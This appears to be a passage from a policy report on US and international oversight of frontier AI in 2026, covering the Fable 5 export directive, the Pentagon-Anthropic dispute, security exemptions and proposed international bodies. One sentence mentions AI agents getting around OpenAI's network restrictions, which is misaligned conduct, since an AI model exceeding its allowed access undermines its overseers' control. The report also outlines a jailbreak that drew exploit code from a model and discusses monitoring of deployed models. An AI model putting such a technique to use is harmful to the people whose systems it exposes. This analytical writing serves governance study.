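Opponents also fear that officials would use a broad safety power to punish companies for other reasons. ARI replies that the government already blocks frontier releases on criteria it has not specified, so a statute could narrow its discretion. Anthropic would narrow that discretion by limiting the agency to listed violations, requiring it to treat models of equal capability alike, and letting developers challenge its decisions in an expedited court process. It also suggests making the agency sue before it can impose any remedy, with temporary measures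 available when a catastrophe is imminent.

ARI would let named senior officials order a model stopped at once. They would then have 72 hours to ask a court to extend the order. If they asked, the order would stay in force during a fast court review, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent.

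That standard suits a model that is already helping someone attack a power grid, but it works less well for a biological danger, where the evidence may be a laboratory's estimate of what a future user could do. A judge might not call that imminent. ARI would expect ordinary standards and examinations to deal with most such cases before an emergency arose. Listing the grounds in the statute has a similar drawback, since Congress cannot list a danger nobody has thought of. ARI would let the regulator add risk areas but not remove the ones in the statute.

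ARI's last safeguard is that the whole regime would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would review each part beforehand. The need for renewal would keep a slow or politicised agency from continuing automatically, but an agency that was working well would also need a new majority in Congress, where in 2026 a single objection was enough to stop a bill.

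## The case for oversight by security agencies

Congress gave no agency the power to block a model in 2026, but the executive branch already had national security powers it could use without a new law. Some people think the agencies that hold these powers should oversee frontier AI. In their view, the gravest dangers involve foreign hackers, spies and weapons of mass destruction, which security agencies already deal with.

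### Threat knowledge and secrecy

A developer can test whether its model finds flaws in software, but it usually doesn't know which foreign group is trying to break into which power company. The National Security Agency (NSA) may know, because it intercepts foreign communications and helps defend the government's most sensitive networks. This knowledge matters more as models improve. In a summary of the president's June 2026 order on AI, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warned that models can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex cyber operations with little human input.

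Some tests also require secrets that a company cannot legally hold. A tester has to know how nuclear weapons work to judge whether an answer would help someone build one, and much of that knowledge is secret. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal. The agency's specialists began testing Claude models in 2024, and the two organisations later built a filter that separated harmful nuclear questions from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in early tests.

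Theft is another concern, because a model's weights (its trained parameters) fit on a few hard drives. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), researchers at the RAND think tank listed 38 ways to attack a developer's security and judged that companies would need the security services' help to resist the most capable states. In June 2026 Trump directed national security agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

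Security agencies' knowledge of attackers is a strong argument for giving them oversight of AI risks involving cyberattacks and weapons. It is a fairly weak argument for loss of control, where overseers need to understand the models themselves. When AI agents got around OpenAI's network restrictions, no foreign government had sent them and the evidence was in the company's own records, so an intelligence agency would have had no obvious advantage.

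### Proposals for a government AI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the security argument much further in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to surpass human experts within a few years and thought no start-up could protect such a system from Chinese spies. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would run a project to build such AI, with researchers working in secure facilities. AI companies would join as partners or contractors, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon. He trusted a government chain of command with that much power more than he trusted a chief executive. He also thought a secure lead over China would give the United States time to slow down for safety.

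In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, made a similar idea its leading recommendation. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at all kinds of mental work. The commission mainly wanted to beat China, so its recommendation is better evidence of support for a race than of support for government safety oversight.

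In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected that an American crash programme would provoke China to retaliate, perhaps by sabotaging data centres. Secrecy did not fully protect the original Manhattan Project, since the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. A government that built its own models would also have to inspect itself.

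The main plans of 2026, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and ARI, would all leave frontier development with the companies. The administration compared its Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, to the Manhattan Project, but the mission is an Energy Department programme for using AI in science. In July 2026 Altman disputed reports that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake, according to Smillie (2026) in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*. Even if the reports were true, a stake that small would give the government little say over how OpenAI builds its models.

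### The executive order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to design a voluntary system:

1. The agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities.
2. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
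3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure find and fix their own flaws.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release to partners, and the public release may come even later. The order expressly bars using this system to create mandatory licensing. A developer can decline to take part, or take part and still release the model after a bad result.

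Secrecy makes the test harder to game, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the threshold makes sense. And the test covers only cyber abilities, so a model with an alarming knowledge of pathogens could fall outside the system.

The NSA sets the threshold, but the Commerce Department manages the reviews. By early October, the department had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Curi reports. The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators could share information about software flaws and distribute patches. The clearinghouse is probably the least controversial part of the order, because it needs the government's contacts and gives officials no power over a model's release.

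### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

Ten days after the order, the government went well beyond voluntary review. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even within the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known US use of export controls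 of this kind.

The letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around a model's safeguards. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the concern to researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House.

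Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and that the flaws were minor and already known. It later found that at least eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt almost all new frontier releases. It still wanted government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

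Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but it reports that CAISI tested both the original and revised safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June a letter from the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but it did not mention Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

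By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised officials earlier access to its most advanced models, technical staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to look for and address security risks, according to Reuters reporting carried by DW. He said publicly that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reports.

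OpenAI also came under pressure from the administration, though without a formal order. It first limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners, then released them to the public on 9 July after officials approved. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not say what they were, according to Smillie. He welcomed government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". The administration had interrupted one leading developer's release and delayed another's within about five weeks of signing an order that ruled out compulsory approval.

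### Fast action without published rules

Defenders can point out that the government acted three days after Fable's release, faster than a court or legislature normally would. A Commerce Department spokesman, Benno Kass, said that "in just two weeks" officials had protected both security and American leadership in AI. The threat of a continued shutdown may also have won commitments from Anthropic that a request would not have.

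The episode is much weaker evidence that security agencies know more than companies do. The warning apparently came from Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic but also builds competing models. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but this did not prevent the dispute. A civilian department issued the directive, and a civilian testing body checked the fix.

Officials also had no agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak must be before they intervene. Anthropic has since begun drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The last column of the table applies the draft's four criteria to the Amazon technique, based on Anthropic's account of it.

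| Criterion | What it measures | The Amazon technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools | Low, since weaker models could do the same |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works for | Apparently low |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort an attack would take | Uncertain; the request was simple, but the model demonstrated only one exploit |
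| Discoverability | How easily others could obtain the technique | Possibly high, since it resembled ordinary programming work |

The technique looks minor on the first two criteria but may be more worrying on the other two. The verdict would depend on how officials weighed the four scores, and the published draft does not specify the weighting. Even a rough standard would have given Anthropic and the government something specific to argue about.

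Critics object most to the lack of procedure. Officials published no criteria in advance and held no hearing, and Anthropic had no clear route to a quick appeal. Export law makes this easy because in 2018 Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review. That exemption is reasonable when officials need to stop a shipment of missile parts, but it is harder to justify for a product that, by Anthropic's count, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

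Just Security reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the directive "baffling". The administration was willing to loosen controls on advanced chip sales to China, yet it had cut off allies who were using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems. Adam Thierer thought Anthropic had invited such controls with its warnings, but still saw a "significant escalation in the politicization of AI".

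The damage to trust abroad could outlast the two-week shutdown. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". If allied governments respond by switching to non-US models, US agencies will have less influence over the AI systems those countries use.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October the administration gave the head of the intelligence services a formal part in AI policy. Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include:

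- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, whom Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, describes as joint head with Clayton;
- the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office;
- David Sacks.

The Force coordinates policy and has no licensing power. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, dates the start of that period to 15 October, when the group adopted its charter, so the report would be due around 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, the group asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The study's scope is much broader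 than the cyber test in the June order.

The Force also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Force has no statute of its own to enforce that warning, but after June, companies have reason to take it seriously.

In remarks quoted by Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026), Clayton said the president wanted the group to ensure "that we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and to put Americans' interests first. Another aim is to prevent "overregulation", according to the title of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The members disagree about how to balance these goals. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Wiles have encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worry that it could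 slow development or protect the leading companies from competition, Curi reports. An intelligence director has practice in getting rival agencies to cooperate, but he can't determine from that experience which camp is right.

### When the overseer is also a customer

On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum telling the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). An agency that wants a model for its own work has a reason to approve it quickly and to resent any safeguard that gets in the way. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued. A company in that position could reasonably doubt that the same department would review its models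 only for safety.

Security agencies may also want to use the flaws they find. The NSA reportedly exploited a weakness in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company. Hackers published the agency's tool for exploiting it, EternalBlue, in 2017, and the WannaCry attack used the tool a month later to disrupt businesses and British hospitals. An NSA tester who found that a new model was exceptionally good at breaking into networks would face a similar choice between reporting the danger and keeping it secret so that the agency could use the model.

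Buying AI gives the government some leverage, because even without a licensing law it can refuse to buy a model that fails a test. According to an expert commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, what governments and businesses buy over the next three years will decide which suppliers operate at scale "and on whose terms". But the government can bargain only if it can switch suppliers, which becomes harder once the military depends on two or three of them.

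### A small unit with security clearances

Some AI tests will need classified information no matter who runs them, so the practical question is how much of the work has to be secret. Nguyen and colleagues propose a small group with security clearances and three levels of disclosure for an industry body, and this arrangement could work for a government agency too.

Under such a system, the government could have announced on 12 June that it was restricting Fable over a suspected weakness in its cyber safeguards. Anthropic would have received the Amazon report and the exact prompts, and could have started fixing the weakness that evening. Cleared officials would have withheld only intelligence about who might be trying to use the technique. Anthropic says it instead received some verbal evidence and a letter without details.

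Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a civilian body can do sensitive testing. It is part of the science and technology department, employs its own researchers and works with the intelligence services. It helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. But it cannot block a model, so it has never had to defend a shutdown against a developer's objections.

A US agency with that power would need a way to hear appeals involving secret evidence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, already rules on classified surveillance requests in closed hearings. But it usually hears only the government's side and has rejected very few requests. An AI company would need lawyers with security clearances who could see and challenge the evidence, and a judge who could rule within days.

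## Why AI laws exempt military and security uses, and the case against it

A testing unit with security clearances could examine a model before its developer sells it, but AI law mostly doesn't cover what armies and intelligence services then do with the model. Legislators and treaty negotiators have included security exemptions, which are clauses that exclude military, defence or national security uses.

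### How the exemptions work

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that companies sell or agencies use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever carries out the work. A private contractor is therefore exempt when it builds a targeting system for an army, but a defence ministry could still fall under the Act if it used AI for a civil purpose, such as screening applicants for office jobs.

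The word "exclusively" matters when a system has both civilian and military customers. Under *Recital 24* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, part of the Act's official reasons, a company that sells one system for civil and military purposes must comply with the Act, although the army's own use stays exempt. If someone later uses a military system for policing or disaster relief, the Act applies, and the new user must make sure the system complies.

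The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence, and countries are "not required" to apply it to national security activities, though they may. According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the national security exemption covers private companies as well as public bodies, but only "if and insofar" as their activity relates to national security. The convention still applies to dual-use systems when they are used for other purposes, and to ordinary police work. Exempt activities must still comply with human rights treaties, which generally require any interference with rights to be lawful, necessary and proportionate.

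The United States has no general AI law, but it has rules for the government's own use of AI. Federal agencies ordinarily follow guidance from the White House budget office, while separate rules apply to "national security systems", which agencies or their contractors run for purposes such as intelligence, commanding troops or operating weapons. In June 2026 Trump ordered a new policy for these systems within 90 days. According to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the policy should match the ordinary rules as far as possible, but only "to the extent appropriate".

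| | What decides whether a use is exempt | Private contractors | One model with civil and military users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Purpose | Exempt for the same purposes as an army | The seller must comply; the army's own use is exempt |
| Council of Europe convention | Purpose | Exempt for the same purposes as a public body | The convention covers only the other uses |
| US federal rules | The system's function, if an agency or its contractor runs it | Follow the separate rules when they run such a system for an agency | Each deployment follows the rules for its own function |

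### A model that moves from civil to military use

Suppose a European company sells software that searches video for a particular person's face.

1. Police forces buy it to look for suspects in recorded footage. The Act applies and treats this as a high-risk use, with duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight.
2. An army buys the same product to guard its bases. The army's use is exempt, but the company still has to comply because it also sells to the police.
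3. The company trains a special version on classified footage and sells it only to defence ministries. The Act does not cover that version.
4. The police borrow the special version to scan the crowd at a demonstration. The Act applies again, and it bans most live facial recognition by police in public places.
5. The government declares the demonstration a threat to national security, and its intelligence service scans the crowd instead. The government now has an argument that the use is exempt.

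The software and the crowd are the same in the last two steps. The main difference is how the government describes its purpose.

A developer's own checks can also weaken when its model moves to military use. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this happening with Anthropic's Claude. The public version has safeguards that can detect harmful requests in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, only records a risk score for each request. It cannot block requests, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon also permitted more uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only by contract. Anthropic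 could not enforce those limits technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

### Why governments want exemptions

Some of the reasons are constitutional. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states, so the EU could not easily have regulated it. The Council of Europe based its defence exemption on its own statute, which has excluded defence from its work since 1949.

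A more practical reason for the exemption is secrecy. The AI Act requires companies to register many high-risk systems in a largely public database, and an entry explaining how an army finds its targets would help an enemy hide. That is a good reason to keep the records secret, but a weaker reason to have no outside inspector, because an inspector can hold a security clearance.

Defenders also point out that other law already covers military AI. The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon, and most countries are bound by treaty to check that each new weapon is lawful. The United States has not joined that treaty, but the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own rules. Its Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. These rules apply much more to weapons than to domestic surveillance,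 which the laws of war do not govern. They also mostly leave each military to review itself, with no general duty to publish the results.

Finally, states might refuse to sign a treaty that covered their armies and spies. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes such exemptions as "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". Nobody knows how many countries would have rejected a stricter text, but the concern is reasonable. A convention that lost several large countries over military AI would protect fewer people from harmful civil uses.

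### The case against exemptions

Critics object that the most serious uses receive the least outside scrutiny. Under the AI Act, a company has to document a tool that ranks job applicants, but not one used only to rank bombing targets. In 2024, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, and two colleagues argued that policymakers had concentrated on whether chatbots might help someone build a biological weapon, and had neglected the surveillance and targeting that militaries were already doing with AI. They also warned that personal data in commercial models could be used to help select targets, and suggested keeping military systems separate from those models. NSPM-11 takes nearly the opposite approach, since it requires security agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI.

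Another problem is that the government claiming an exemption usually decides what counts as national security. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that national security is hard to separate from public security, and that the Act's exception fits poorly with earlier European case law. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that governments requiring phone companies to keep customers' data could not escape EU privacy law just by invoking national security. The AI Act, by contrast, exempts companies as well as governments. A court might still read the exception narrowly, but someone would first have to learn of a secret use and sue.

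The terms "military" and "defence" are not much clearer. In a critique of an early draft, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law noted that the EU treaties seem to distinguish between the two, citing a clause on "military" or "defence" implications (ECNL, 2022).

Contractors can benefit from this vagueness. A company that sold surveillance software only to an intelligence agency could claim the same exemption as the agency. But the convention's clause doesn't cover a contractor's civil work, so Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) slightly overstates its reach by calling it a "blanket exemption". Similarly, under the AI Act, one military sale doesn't exempt a product that the company also sells to civilians.

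Other critics worry about exceptions for the police. In 2021 the European Data Protection Supervisor (the EU's privacy watchdog) and its national counterparts warned that excluding international police cooperation from the Act could let authorities get around it. Statewatch objects in *Cop out* that AI could give discriminatory policing "a veneer of technical objectivity".

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

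In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing.

According to the order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

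Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even on non-military work. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

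The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, in 2025 against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, and the courts disagreed.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the first procurement law. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case rested on distrust of the company. Lin granted Anthropic a permanent injunction but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

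On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

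The two courts disagree less about the risk than it seems. Lin found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model the Pentagon had already installed. But Anthropic also trains the next model, and could in theory build in a limit that the Pentagon did not want. The risk then depends largely on how well the Pentagon can test a new model. Lin noted that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies already evaluate each version before use, and that the government never explained why those tests would miss such a change. The appeals judges were more doubtful. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May.

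The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued in a brief supporting the Pentagon that officials who answer to the president and the public should make decisions about war. It also argued that a vendor able to withhold its technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. This is a strong case against letting a company veto military operations. But if companies should not set the limits, someone else must, and neither ruling settled whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing.

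### What NSPM-11 changed

On 5 June, while both cases were pending, Trump turned the Pentagon's complaint about vendors into general policy with a memorandum, NSPM-11. It requires security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies should also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant exceptions for up to a year but must report each one to two White House advisers.

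Lin found that Anthropic could not access Claude Gov once the Pentagon had it. If so, the model already met the technical part of this requirement. It is less clear whether a contract that forbids certain uses would count as a way to "prevent use". A company that discovered a dangerous flaw in its model would also need the government's approval before disabling or changing the version the military was using.

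Trump also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject and its guidance. The Biden rules had banned specific uses, such as taking humans out of critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 has broader prohibitions, on censorship, ideological bias and "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for following them. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a commentary by the privacy group EPIC, calls NSPM-11's commitment to civil liberties "lip service". NSPM-11 does order standard testing methods and a yearly review of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive, but everyone doing this work belongs to the executive branch.

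Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, told Just Security that the memorandum was a "study in conflicting impulses", because the government wants as much commercial AI as possible but fears the limits that companies build into it. A week later, the government made Anthropic cut off allied governments from Mythos 5, subjecting them to the kind of interruption it wanted to avoid itself.

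### Who could check secret uses

The simplest remedy is to narrow the exemption. The European Commission's original 2021 draft of the AI Act exempted only systems "exclusively" for military purposes, and later versions added national security. Legislators could return to the original wording, or require a written justification that a court can review. In the facial recognition example, the intelligence service would then have to show why the demonstration threatened the state. However, a narrower exemption only helps if someone outside the agency knows that the system is being used.

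States could also negotiate a separate agreement on military AI, which would avoid the objection that a human rights body or the EU has no authority over defence. The United States launched a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023, and dozens of countries have endorsed it. But the declaration is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections.

Legislative committees have more authority, since they can hold closed hearings and cut a programme's budget. Congress could write Anthropic's two limits into law, which would address AFPI's objection that unelected executives should not set them. But committees have few technical staff and rely heavily on what agencies tell them. When Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk, the law required him to notify Congress and to find that no less intrusive measure would work. Lin found that Hegseth's letters to the committees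 described no alternatives the Pentagon had considered.

Inspectors with security clearances could check how agencies use AI. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, leads an office that inspects the intelligence agencies, and judges must approve the agencies' most intrusive warrants. A similar inspector for AI could examine a sample of requests to Claude Gov and the risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, then report in secret to a committee on whether anyone was using the model for mass surveillance. This would probably be the most useful addition to the current system, because it would check actual use without giving a vendor control over it.

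Inspectors also need protection from the officials they inspect. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, along with more than a dozen others, in January 2025. The head of the Government Accountability Office is safer because only Congress can remove him, and the office already employs auditors with clearances. But intelligence agencies have often resisted the office's requests for access, so Congress would probably have to spell out the office's right to see their AI systems.

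## The case for international institutions

A national regulator has no authority over laboratories in other countries. Supporters of international institutions think even a well-run regulator will fail for this reason. Their proposals range from a scientific panel that only writes reports to a treaty that would stop the most advanced AI development for decades.

### Why national rules may not be enough

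Someone in one country can use a model from a second country to design a pathogen, then release the pathogen in a third. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that national regulation may therefore fail to protect people even in the country that adopts it. Canada could test every model its companies build and still suffer an outbreak of a pathogen designed with an untested foreign model.

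Countries also compete much as companies do, so a government that slows its own developers may lose the lead to a rival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Finally, most people have no vote in the countries that produce frontier models. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to UN figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). All other countries share the remaining 10%, but their citizens use the models and bear some of the risk.

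A jurisdiction with a large market can sometimes regulate foreign AI companies without an international agreement. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe, and they may find it cheaper to follow its rules everywhere than to build a separate product for Europe. But the EU has little influence over developers that don't need European customers.

### Five jobs for an international body

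Maas and Villalobos, in *International AI Institutions* (2023), reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. Ho and colleagues list eight functions and group them into four possible institutions. Most of the proposals give an international body one or more of these five jobs:

- Scientific assessment: establishing what experts know about AI's risks and benefits.
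- Standard-setting: agreeing on minimum rules and helping countries adopt them.
- Inspection: checking that countries or companies follow the rules.
- Shared research: pooling money, computers and scientists in a joint laboratory.
- Limits on development: forbidding some kinds of AI, or AI above a certain scale.

Maas and Villalobos also include emergency response and sharing benefits with poorer countries. Sharing benefits can also give a country more reason to accept inspections, if it expects access to useful AI.

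### A panel like the climate panel

The usual model for scientific assessment is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments nominate scientists, who write long assessments by reviewing published studies rather than doing new research. For one recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers. Government representatives then approve a summary line by line, but they cannot make changes that contradict the full report. The process is slow, but a government that has approved every line will find it awkward to reject the findings later.

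Ho and colleagues propose a similar Commission on Frontier AI, which would inform policy without prescribing it. It would have less research to draw on than the IPCC, since the risks of advanced AI have been studied relatively little. AI researchers also often need companies to give them data, whereas climate scientists can take their own measurements. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that smaller, less formal panels might keep up with AI better.

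### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each government supervises its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country's supervision falls short.

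For AI, the process would run as follows:

1. Participating countries agree on minimum standards.
2. Each country writes them into law. Its own regulator licenses frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres.
3. The organisation audits each country's laws and its ability to enforce them.
4. Certified countries refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and stop exporting AI chips to them.
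5. A country must adopt these trade restrictions itself to be eligible for certification.

The last step addresses a common weakness of international agreements. Sanctions cost the country that imposes them, so each government would rather have others impose them. If the restrictions are already in national law, a government has to change the law to avoid enforcing them. However, Trager and colleagues concede that if one important market left, others could follow.

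Under this design, national regulators would handle most contact with companies, which should make trade secrets easier to protect. A country too small to run its own regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. The suggested threshold for licensing a model, 10^24 operations, is a hundredth of California's, although Trager and colleagues expect it to change over time.

Import rules would be hard to apply to software, because a customs officer can turn back a shipment of chips but cannot easily tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes. Withholding advanced chips is probably the stronger threat, because few countries can make them.

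### International inspectors in data centres

An agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would send its own staff to the places where companies train AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes how this might develop. National regulators would first require data centre audits, independent tests during training and approval for frontier training runs. In time, countries could let international auditors into the same data centres to run tests and check the facilities against a common standard.

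In 2023, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI founders suggested a stronger agency for "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency could also restrict how widely a company deployed a system and set security requirements for it.

International inspectors have less reason than a home government to protect a national champion, but they may learn secrets their own governments want. Trager and colleagues note that some countries are thought to have used the IAEA to obtain nuclear secrets, and an inspector who saw a leading developer's training methods could take home knowledge worth billions of dollars. The IAEA took about 40 years to acquire its inspection powers, so an AI agency could also take a long time to become effective.

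### A joint laboratory

CERN, the European physics laboratory, lets countries share equipment that few of them could afford alone. Plans for a "CERN for AI" differ on what the laboratory would do. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, called for a publicly overseen facility with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, where researchers would build open models. Ho and colleagues prefer an AI Safety Project that would study how to make models safer. Companies would give the project's researchers access to their models. To prevent leaks, the project would limit what each researcher could see.

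A safety laboratory might draw its staff from the companies' own safety teams, and those teams would then have less influence over products. It would also depend on companies for access.

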